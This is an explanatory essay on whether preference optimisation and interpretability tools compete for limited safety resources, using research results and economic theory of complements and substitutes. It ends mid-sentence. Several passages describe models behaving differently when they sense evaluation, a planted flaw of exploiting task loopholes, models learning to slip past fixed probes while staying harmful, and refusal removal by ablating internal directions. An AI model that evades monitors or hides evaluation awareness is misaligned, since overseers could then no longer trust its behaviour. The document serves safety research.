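# Preference Optimisation and Interpretability as Competitors for Limited Safety Resources

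## Preference optimisation, interpretability tools and the dispute over comparing them

Preference optimisation and interpretability are two approaches to making large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, safe to use. Preference optimisation trains a model to produce outputs that people or other models judge better. Interpretability tools read or change a model's internal computation. Both belong to production alignment, the methods a developer uses to make the models it deploys behave as intended, before and after release.

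People disagree about whether it makes sense to ask which has the larger share of production alignment, preference optimisation or interpretability. Some say the comparison is confused because the tools do different jobs. Others reply that both draw on the same researchers, computing power, response time and safety reviews, so a developer who puts more into one has less for the other.

### How preference optimisation works

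In pretraining, the developer adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. The model is not yet a good assistant, because plausible text includes plenty of bad advice. Preference optimisation further trains the model on a ranking of the answers it might give.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model drafts two answers. One recommends cold water and a stain remover. The other recommends a hot iron, which would set the stain. A human rater picks the first, and the developer stores the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. A preference dataset is a large collection of such comparisons.

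Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes back to work published in 2017, turns the comparisons into new weights. The account in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) divides the process into two stages. The developer begins by training a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, links scores to choices:

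$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points has a chance of about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices the raters made. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for diverging from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty is meant to stop the optimisation from moving too far from the model that originally generated plausible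 language.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It applies a loss, a number that training tries to make small, straight to the language model $\pi$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The two fractions measure how much more likely each answer is than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's. After an update on the wine-stain example, the cold-water answer is slightly more likely, relative to the hot-iron answer, than it was before.

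In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model compares the answers instead of a human, guided by a written set of principles, or "constitution". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that plan and use tools, groups RLHF, RLAIF and the direct methods into one preference optimisation family. All of them depend on the quality of the judgements. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that RLHF relies on raters being able to recognise a good answer and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully. If raters reward confident errors, training makes such errors more common.

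### Probes, steering and circuit-level analysis

When a language model processes a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one stage of the network to the next. Interpretability tools work on these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind builds one. They collect prompts with labels for harmful and harmless, run each prompt through the model, and record the activations $\mathbf{x}_j$ for each token $j$ (a word or piece of a word) at a point around the middle of the network. They then train the classifier to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by learned weights and averages over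 the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{j} + b\right)$$

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the service can block the reply or pass the request to a slower check. The probe should flag a request for a program that copies a colleague's saved passwords, but not a question about how to store one's own. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. A probe takes much less computation to run because it reuses computation the model has already performed (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*).

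Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. In the version Dung and Mai describe, researchers show the model examples of a concept such as honesty and look for the corresponding direction in activation space. They can then add or subtract a multiple of that direction while the model runs, without changing its weights. The best-known demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers found the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models and amplified it. The model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

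Circuit-level analysis traces how one internal concept leads to another as a language model reaches an answer. Most single neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas, so researchers first use a sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that match cleaner concepts, called features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. In Amodei's example, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". In 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

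### Training, pre-release testing and deployment

Preference optimisation takes place after pretraining. Dung and Mai call RLHF a "default ingredient" of many language model pipelines, and recent Anthropic documents support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, describes further training, after pretraining, aimed at the values in the company's constitution. It also mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. Neither document gives the proportion of training that used preferences. The effect stays in the weights after training, so the developer needs no extra machinery to maintain it.

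Circuit-level analysis and steering have found practical use mostly in pre-release testing. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features drive which others. Anthropic also used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of being under evaluation and ran behavioural audits on the steered model, because a model may behave well only when its surroundings look like a test. Another tool in the same assessment translated activations into readable sentences. Using it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which the model's activations suggested an awareness of being evaluated that its written output never mentioned.

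The interpretability tool relevant to deployment is the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their results informed Google's use of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. They turned to monitoring partly because current techniques for training a model to refuse harmful requests are not robust enough on their own. Probes are still far from universal. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues named three obstacles to wide adoption: probes alone are less accurate than monitors built on a full language model, they have trouble locating the harmful part of a long conversation, and they are practical only if engineers build them into the software that serves the model.

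### The 2028 question and the objection to it

The dispute began with a forecasting question: will preference optimisation still dominate production alignment in 2028, or will production alignment shift to interpretability tools?

Recent changes in interpretability research give some reason to compare it with preference optimisation now. Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The two best-known interpretability teams at large developers have since moved towards practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that bear directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term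 effort to understand models completely to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One motive was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Anthropic's team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training, where preference optimisation has mostly been used without interpretability.

These are changes in what interpretability researchers work on, and they don't show how much of production alignment the results will make up. The objection is that "how much" has no good meaning here.

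1. Preference optimisation and interpretability tools do different jobs: preference optimisation shapes a model's behaviour, and interpretability tools examine the model or watch over it.
2. It makes sense to compare shares only between rivals for the same job.
3. Therefore the question of which has the larger share of production alignment is confused.

Amodei offers the clearest case for the first premise. He hopes that models can eventually be given a "brain scan", to be used alongside training as doctors use MRI scans alongside drugs. A doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. Hospitals use both and would not ask which contributes more to curing people.

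In a footnote to the essay, Amodei compares safety methods to the training and test sets used in machine learning. Engineers fit a system to the training set and judge it on the test set, which they keep back so that the system cannot simply learn the answers. He proposes treating RLHF, constitutional AI (training against written principles) and similar methods as the training set, and interpretability as the test set. Training rewards a model for appearing aligned, and the model might learn only the appearance. Inspecting its internals is useful because the training did not shape the result. He therefore argues that developers of production models should be very hesitant to train directly on the output of interpretability tools, since that destroys the independence of the signal. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, since each change they make in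 response leaks a little of the test into the training, though much more slowly. If a developer keeps training a model until a probe for deception stops detecting any, the model may have stopped deceiving, or the deception may now take a form the probe does not pick up.

If Amodei is right, interpretability tools are useful partly because they test the results of alignment training rather than doing the training. A developer who used them instead of ordinary alignment training would have no results to test. The two jobs may not always be so distinct, since steering, for example, changes a model's behaviour directly.

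The wider literature on layered safety supports the second premise. Qi and colleagues conclude their review of safety methods by arguing that the methods are "complementary, not substitutable", because each addresses a different kind of failure. A check on an AI agent's actions cannot fully undo the damage if an attacker has poisoned the information the agent takes in, but the check is still needed when that information is clean. They take the same view of training-time and runtime measures. Training-time measures, which include preference optimisation, can make unsafe behaviour rarer but cannot cover every condition in deployment, so runtime measures such as anomaly detection have to catch what remains.

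Qi and colleagues write about protections for AI agents. They do not set RLHF against interpretability by name or discuss what share of resources each should get. They advise designers not to leave out a layer. The objection goes further, from "do not choose between them" to "do not compare their sizes". Both sides use "complementary" in its everyday sense, which is looser than its meaning in economics.

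### The reply

The reply can accept that the tools do different jobs. It attacks the second premise of the objection, and holds that two things can be rivals without doing the same job if they need the same inputs. Soup and bread go well together on a restaurant table, and in the kitchen they still compete for the one cook's morning. In numbered form:

1. Preference optimisation and interpretability tools draw on common resources: researchers, computing power, the time available for a response, and the evidence that reviewers weigh before a release.
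2. The limits on those resources bind.
3. Therefore, at the margin, more of one tool means less of the other.
4. Therefore shares reflect a real choice by the developer, and it is possible to measure them.

Two tools compete for a resource when giving more of it to one leaves less for the other. A researcher who spends a month improving a reward model does not spend that month on circuits. Preference optimisation and interpretability can also compete for labelled data. Preference optimisation needs labelled comparisons, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most interpretability tools for detection and control need training of their own, on labelled examples or a ready-made dictionary of features.

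The reply needs the premise about limits because overlap alone would not be enough. A limit binds when the developer has used up the supply, so that relaxing the limit would change what the developer does. If some chips stand idle, the interpretability team can use them and the preference optimisation team loses nothing. The words "at the margin" refer to the next researcher or the next hour of computing, with the total held fixed. A company that doubles its safety budget can expand both kinds of work in the same year. This is consistent with the reply, according to which each addition could have gone to the other use.

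Writers who stress how well the tools fit together also discuss priorities. Dung and Mai find RLHF, RLAIF and interpretability-based methods largely compatible and easy to combine, but argue that research effort should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even over techniques that fail less often. Amodei gives interpretability a separate role from training and urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to "allocate more resources" to it. Neither work identifies what a developer would have to cut to make room, and the argument that compatible methods still compete for resources depends on something having to be cut.

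*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) examined the titles of 28,560 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2023 and 2025. It estimates that papers on alignment during training outnumbered papers on safeguards around a deployed model, such as permission checks and monitors, by 8 to 12 times. These categories don't match preference optimisation and interpretability, since many safeguards around a model have nothing to do with its activations. A count of papers is also weak evidence of what developers do in production, where one engineer's probe may screen millions of conversations and never appear at a conference. Any figure for a method's share of safety work needs a stated total and unit, because the same developer could show very different shares in salaries, in chip-hours and in the fraction of traffic that a tool covers.

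## Function: what each tool does and where their jobs overlap

A tool's job depends on how the developer uses it. The same probe can screen customers' messages in one product and supply the reward for training in another. The objection's first premise, that preference optimisation shapes a model while interpretability tools inspect it, therefore does not always hold. Production alignment involves at least four functions, and the table lists each tool under the functions for which developers or researchers have used it.

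| Function | What it means | Preference optimisation | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping behaviour | Making the model act as intended | RLHF, RLAIF and DPO | Steering; probes that supply a training signal |
| Detecting bad behaviour in use | Noticing trouble during a live conversation | No direct role | Probes |
| Diagnosing causes | Finding out why the model acts as it does | No direct role | Circuit-level analysis; sparse autoencoder features |
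| Verifying before release | Checking that the finished model is safe enough to deploy | No direct role | Features, attribution graphs and steering in audits |

Amodei describes an exercise in which an Anthropic "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to diagnose it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Further preference training might have weakened the flaw, but it would not have revealed what the flaw was.

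Shaping is different because both columns of the table have an entry for it. Dung and Mai sort safety methods similarly. They use "forward alignment" for methods that make a system safe through training or design, and "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. They put interpretability-based interventions such as steering under forward alignment, alongside RLHF.

### Steering against training and prompting

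Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set steering directly against the usual ways of changing a model's answers. They took 500 concepts from a public list of sparse autoencoder features for Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. For each concept they assembled 144 training examples. Half were answers that another language model wrote to include the concept, and half were Gemma's own ordinary answers. Each method then had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

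$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero.

The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a passage. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

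| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (small added weight matrices) | 0.62 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The linear probe was among the best tools for detecting concepts and one of the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept is often of little use for changing it. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following the instruction. In this comparison, steering and fine-tuning did the same job, and fine-tuning did it better. However, the fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good examples and used no preference comparisons, and most of the concepts had little to do with safety.

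Part of the gap may come from how researchers choose features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled sparse autoencoder features with a supervised procedure and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark.

Kurzeja and a co-author found that prompting could do the same job as steering vectors on larger, commercial models. They used a preference loss to train vectors for two versions of Gemini 1.5. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by more than 10%. On the next release of the models, simple prompts had become much more effective and the vectors did not beat them, so the pair ended the project.

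A score on one benchmark leaves out some of steering's advantages. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues for treating steering, like fine-tuning, as a form of model adaptation, but one that a developer can apply, adjust or remove instantly. The two methods also produce somewhat different changes. A typical block of a language model takes in activations $x$ and passes on $x + F(x)$. Fine-tuning alters $F$, while steering shifts the whole sum. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), training both at once gave better results than training either alone.

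Steering need not be temporary either, since a developer can write it into the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), such edits survived further fine-tuning in five models, even in runs where the steered behaviour faded. The experiments did not compare these models with ones that had learned the same behaviour through training alone.

### Persona vectors: steering during training

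A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To find one, researchers average the activations over answers that display the trait, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three uses: monitoring the trait, suppressing it by subtracting the vector while the model runs, and adding the vector during fine-tuning to prevent the trait from developing.

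The last of these, preventative steering, counterintuitively adds the unwanted trait's vector during training. If the training data would push the model towards flattery, the developer adds the flattery vector to the activations. The vector supplies that push, so there is less pressure on the weights to shift towards flattery. The developer removes the vector when training ends.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tried this on a common problem, which is that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can make it hallucinate more. They collected 1,000 facts from after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and turned each into 20 question-and-answer conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards returned hallucination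 to its original level, but accuracy dropped to 37%. Adding the vector during fine-tuning controlled hallucination equally well and left accuracy at 79%.

A later audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, had less encouraging results. They fine-tuned three open models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, and added the vector at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had added it at every layer. Even at the strongest setting, the hallucination score stayed at 70% or higher on all three models.

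The steering also changed behaviour it was not meant to affect. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 72% to 4%, while the sycophancy vector raised it on Llama-3.1-8B from 8% to 12%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

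Both studies used fine-tuning without the vector as their baseline. Persona vectors clearly shape behaviour, but neither study tried to correct the unwanted trait with preference training, so the vectors have not yet been compared with DPO on the same task.

### Probes and features as training signals

In RLHF the reward usually comes from a judgement of the model's text. Quite different internal processes can produce identical answers, and a reward model given only the text has to score them the same. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls this "textual reward aliasing" and proposes a small reward model that scores reasoning by the model's attention, the internal record of which earlier words it draws on.

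Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of choosing the training pairs for DPO. A small Gemma model without alignment training wrote five replies to each of 10,000 hostile comments. In one run, a toxicity probe picked the best and worst replies as the preferred and rejected answers, and in the other, an ordinary text classifier picked them. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with the probe and to 11% with the classifier, which had an advantage because it also scored the final test. The researchers had not expected the probe to win, since toxicity is easy to see in text, and they ran each version only once.

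*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by a group in Zurich and Tübingen, dispenses with preference pairs. The model writes an answer, a probe scores the activations behind each token, and training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the answer, and $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for the activations $h_t$ at token $t$, which is positive when the probe detects harm. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second penalises drift from the original model on harmless prompts. The researchers updated the probe after each update to the model, so that it kept up with the changing activations.

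They compared this with DPO on Mistral 7B, an open model with little safety training, using the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers. With small datasets, probe training balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO, which matched it only at 5,000 pairs. Probe training beat steering at every dataset size. A separate experiment, which did not include DPO, tested whether a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would stick to its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.75 with the best arrangement of probes.

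A probe for harm shows what to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. The probe-trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one of them explained how to cook chicken fajitas, and many other replies were broken text. A human rater would presumably have preferred a plain refusal, so preference data could still have helped.

Cost is another reason to use internal signals. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. One set of probes finds factual claims in an answer and estimates which are invented. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspect claim, and other probes score the result to provide the reward. Computing those rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the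 judge would have cost about $344,000. The work came from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose broader plan, set out in *Intentional design*, is to use interpretability tools to predict what a model will learn from a piece of data, then intervene so that it learns something else.

Some probes assist training without taking over the job of judging answers. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe estimates the model's expected reward on a given prompt, and the training algorithm uses the estimate as a baseline. A separate verifier still determines which answers are good.

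### Stopping the same answer in training or at runtime

Shaping can also do the job of detection. If a user asks for working ransomware, a model with refusal training declines. A model without it starts to write the program, but a probe on its activations blocks the reply. Either way, the user doesn't get the ransomware. If either refusal training or the probe worked perfectly against such requests, a developer would have little need for the other.

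*Features as Rewards* measures how training and runtime checks work together on one problem, though the problem is invented facts. The full system cut hallucinations by 58%. Training the model accounted for only 10 percentage points of that. Inserting corrections as the model wrote accounted for another 35 by making the rest of the answer more careful, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. On the untrained model, the same monitor with inserted corrections cut hallucinations by about 31%. For this task, a developer who could use only one of the two would have done better with the runtime check, although it caught only about 56% of the trained model's hallucinations.

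Filters and refusal training can replace each other only in some settings. A filter works only where the developer controls the software around the model, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out. It also uses some computing on every request. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it remains in a downloaded copy, but it can be fragile too. When researchers in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments removed the internal directions associated with refusal from Llama 3 8B, the model's score for giving useful answers to harmful requests rose from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same operation changed the probe-trained models' scores by 0.07 at most.

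### The risk of training on a detector

Amodei warned that training on a detector may teach the model to evade it. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes, who quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), thinks they are right about the straightforward version in language models.

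The Zurich and Tübingen group reproduced the failure when they kept their probes fixed. The probe loss fell to zero, but the score for harmful answers stayed above 0.40. Training had moved the models' activations across the probes' boundaries without removing the harmful behaviour.

Updating the probe during training avoided this and kept the model readable. Fresh linear probes trained on the finished models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

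As another precaution, Prasad and colleagues had their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. That model could not raise its reward by rearranging its own activations, although it could still learn to write text that fooled the copy. Byrnes makes a related, more general argument for designs, loosely based on the human brain, in which rewards change what a system wants without directly changing the beliefs that a deception detector reads. He concedes that such a system might stumble on a deception that escapes the detector and repeat it because it is rewarded.

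Neel Nanda, in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026), questions why internals should be off limits when outputs are not. All training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, and a model can exploit any stand-in. The toxicity experiment lends this some support. Newly trained toxicity probes reached an AUROC of only 0.77 after DPO with the text classifier, which involved no probe, compared with 0.93 after DPO with a single probe as judge. If that result holds beyond one run, ordinary preference training can also damage a detector.

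Nanda expected that repeatedly refitting a probe would do more lasting damage than using a fixed one, because it would put pressure on the model's ability to be probed at all. The Zurich and Tübingen results suggest the opposite, but they cover only models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. Critics in the discussion under Nanda's post also worried that AI companies might assume a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Because the fixed probes failed so easily, a developer who trains on one detector should check the model with another that was not used in training.

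### How far the premise survives

The premise holds for diagnosis and for verification before release. Ranking answers does not reveal why a model lied, and another round of training does not test whether the previous round worked.

Preference optimisation and interpretability overlap in shaping a model's behaviour. Steering and fine-tuning are alternative ways to change how a model answers, as is prompting. Probe scores and judgements of text are alternative sources of the training signal, though either can be used in the same DPO run. If the developer runs the service, refusal training and a runtime probe are alternative ways to stop a particular harmful answer.

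The two families also overlap more than the premise suggests. A commenter on Nanda's post said that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on the last layer of activations. The reward model uses its own activations rather than those of the model being trained, but the frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* does nearly the same. Anyone counting each family's share would also have to decide how to classify such hybrids.

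The competition over training signals is so far mostly experimental. In February 2026, Nanda expected that leading developers would not soon use model internals in training because changing their software would be too much trouble. Another participant thought the changes would take a few days.

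## Complements and substitutes: the exact definitions

"Complement" and "substitute" each have several meanings, and the same two tools can be complements in one sense and substitutes in another. So although preference optimisation and interpretability do some different jobs and share others, we can't simply call them complements where the jobs differ and substitutes where they overlap.

Economists have had the same trouble. Lenfant (2006), in *Complementarity and Demand Theory*, describes complementarity as one of the most debated concepts of the 1930s. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution to measure how the division of income between inputs such as labour and capital shifts when their proportions change. This is a question about shares, like the one about production alignment. Other economists then produced many variants. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities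 of Substitution and Complementarity*, sorts ten of them, each useful for a different purpose, and concludes that "there is no one true elasticity of substitution".

Five meanings matter here.

| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Different function | Do the tools do different jobs? |
| Edgeworth complements or substitutes | Does more of one tool raise or lower the marginal value of the other? |
| Complements or substitutes at fixed safety | If one tool gets cheaper and the developer keeps safety the same, does it use more or less of the other? |
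| Complements or substitutes at a fixed budget | If one tool gets cheaper and the developer keeps spending the same, does it use more or less of the other? |
| Competing for a resource | Does giving more of a limited supply to one tool leave less for the other? |

In the formulas below, $P$ is the amount of preference optimisation a developer uses, $I$ is the amount of interpretability work, and $S$ is the safety the two produce, which corresponds to output in economics. The price of a tool is how much of the scarce resource (dollars or researchers' hours) one unit of it requires.

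### Different jobs and Edgeworth complements

Qi and colleagues use "complementary" to mean that safety methods do different jobs. Methods can be complementary in this sense whether an extra interpretability researcher is more valuable or less valuable at a company that already does a lot of preference training.

Edgeworth complementarity, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, answers that question. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define activities as complements in this sense if doing more of some of them increases the returns to doing more of the others. If the developer can vary both tools smoothly, the test is the sign of the cross-partial derivative:

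$$\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial P\,\partial I} > 0 \;\text{(complements)}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial P\,\partial I} < 0 \;\text{(substitutes)}$$

One example is the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula for how inputs combine. In its simplest version, $S = \sqrt{PI}$, the marginal value of interpretability is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{P/I}$. With 25 units of each tool, one more unit of interpretability adds about 0.5 to safety. With 100 units of preference optimisation and the same 25 of interpretability, it adds about 1. More preference optimisation raises the marginal value of interpretability, so the two are Edgeworth complements.

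The developer can also trade one tool for the other. It can reach a safety level of 50 with 100 units of preference optimisation and 25 of interpretability, with 50 of each, or with 25 and 100. Under this formula, each tool can therefore stand in for the other, although a manager who hears that they are complementary might conclude otherwise.

Many real decisions are all-or-nothing: a company either runs a monitor or it doesn't. Milgrom and Roberts give a version of the test that needs no calculus. If 1 means that the developer uses a tool and 0 that it does not, the tools are Edgeworth complements when

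$$S(1,1) - S(1,0) \;\geq\; S(0,1) - S(0,0)$$

The left side is what the second tool adds once the first is in place, and the right side is what it adds alone. The hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues provides all four numbers. Relative to the untrained model, training alone cut hallucinations by 10%, the runtime monitor alone by about 31%, and the two together by 58%. The monitor therefore added 48 percentage points on top of training, compared with about 31 on its own, so training and monitoring are Edgeworth complements for this task. One likely reason is that the training taught the model to respond well to the claims the monitor flags. The training signal came from probes, so we can't infer from this result whether ordinary preference optimisation would also raise a monitor's value.

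Two tools are Edgeworth complements only if the gain from using both exceeds the sum of their separate gains. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, training weights and steering jointly beats using either alone, but that result alone doesn't show that they are complements. Two Edgeworth substitutes can also beat either one alone, provided the second adds something.

Milgrom and Roberts use the idea to explain why Western companies often failed when they copied single features of Japanese business organisation. They argue that each feature made the others more effective, so adopting one on its own could leave a firm worse off even where adopting all of them would have helped. The same could happen with safety tools. Suppose a company hires people to trace the causes of a model's bad behaviour but has nobody who can turn their findings into better training data. Interpretability would add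 almost nothing in a trial at that company, but the result would be weak evidence of its value elsewhere.

### The answer can depend on how one measures safety

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, rejected Edgeworth's test. They were studying consumers, for whom $S$ would be utility, or satisfaction. A person's choices reveal which bundle of goods that person prefers, but not by how much, so an economist may replace the utility scale with any other that keeps the same order. If $F$ converts the old scale into the new one, the cross-partial derivative becomes

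$$F'(S)\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial P\,\partial I} + F''(S)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial P}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}$$

The second term can change the sign. Hicks and Allen wrote that in most cases, whether two goods count as complementary on this test depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Suppose a company's safety score is $\sqrt{PI}$, as before, and the remaining harm is 1 divided by the score. The company considers raising interpretability from 1 unit to 4.

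| Preference optimisation | Rise in the safety score | Fall in remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 (from 1 to 2) | 0.5 (from 1 to 0.5) |
| 4 units | 2 (from 2 to 4) | 0.25 (from 0.5 to 0.25) |

More preference optimisation doubles the value of the extra interpretability when value is measured by the score, but halves it when value is measured by harm prevented. The tools and the facts are the same in both columns.

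The objection is weaker for safety than for a consumer's satisfaction, because harm has natural units. A developer who cares about the number of people defrauded through its model can count them, and the test then gives a definite answer. Anyone who calls two safety tools Edgeworth complements should state the unit, especially because layers that fail independently are Edgeworth substitutes when measured by the number of harms they stop. In the hallucination experiment, the verdict is the same in points and in percentages. The monitor removed 31% of the untrained model's hallucinations and 53% of those that remained after training.

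### Substitutes at fixed safety

In place of Edgeworth's test, Hicks and Allen looked at how easily one good can replace another while the consumer stays equally well off. For a developer, the equivalent is to hold safety fixed. The curve through all the combinations of $P$ and $I$ that give the same safety is an isoquant. Its slope is the rate at which the developer can swap one tool for the other, and the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how quickly that rate changes along the curve:

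$$\sigma = \frac{d\ln(I/P)}{d\ln\left(\frac{\partial S/\partial P}{\partial S/\partial I}\right)}$$

A cost-minimising developer keeps the ratio of marginal values in the denominator equal to the ratio of prices. So if preference optimisation becomes 1% more expensive relative to interpretability, the developer raises the ratio of interpretability to preference optimisation by about $\sigma$ percent.

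When $\sigma$ is infinite, the isoquant is a straight line. The tools are perfect substitutes, and the developer buys whichever achieves the same result for less money. When $\sigma$ is zero, the isoquant is a right angle. This is the Leontief function, in which inputs work only in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. The Cobb–Douglas function lies between these cases, with $\sigma = 1$.

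The measure has no negative values, and with only two inputs there is no such thing as complements at fixed safety. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) proves the equivalent result for two consumer goods. The reason is simple. If interpretability gets cheaper and the developer uses more of it, safety rises. To bring safety back to its old level the developer has to use less of something, and preference optimisation is the only other input. In symbols, a move along the isoquant satisfies

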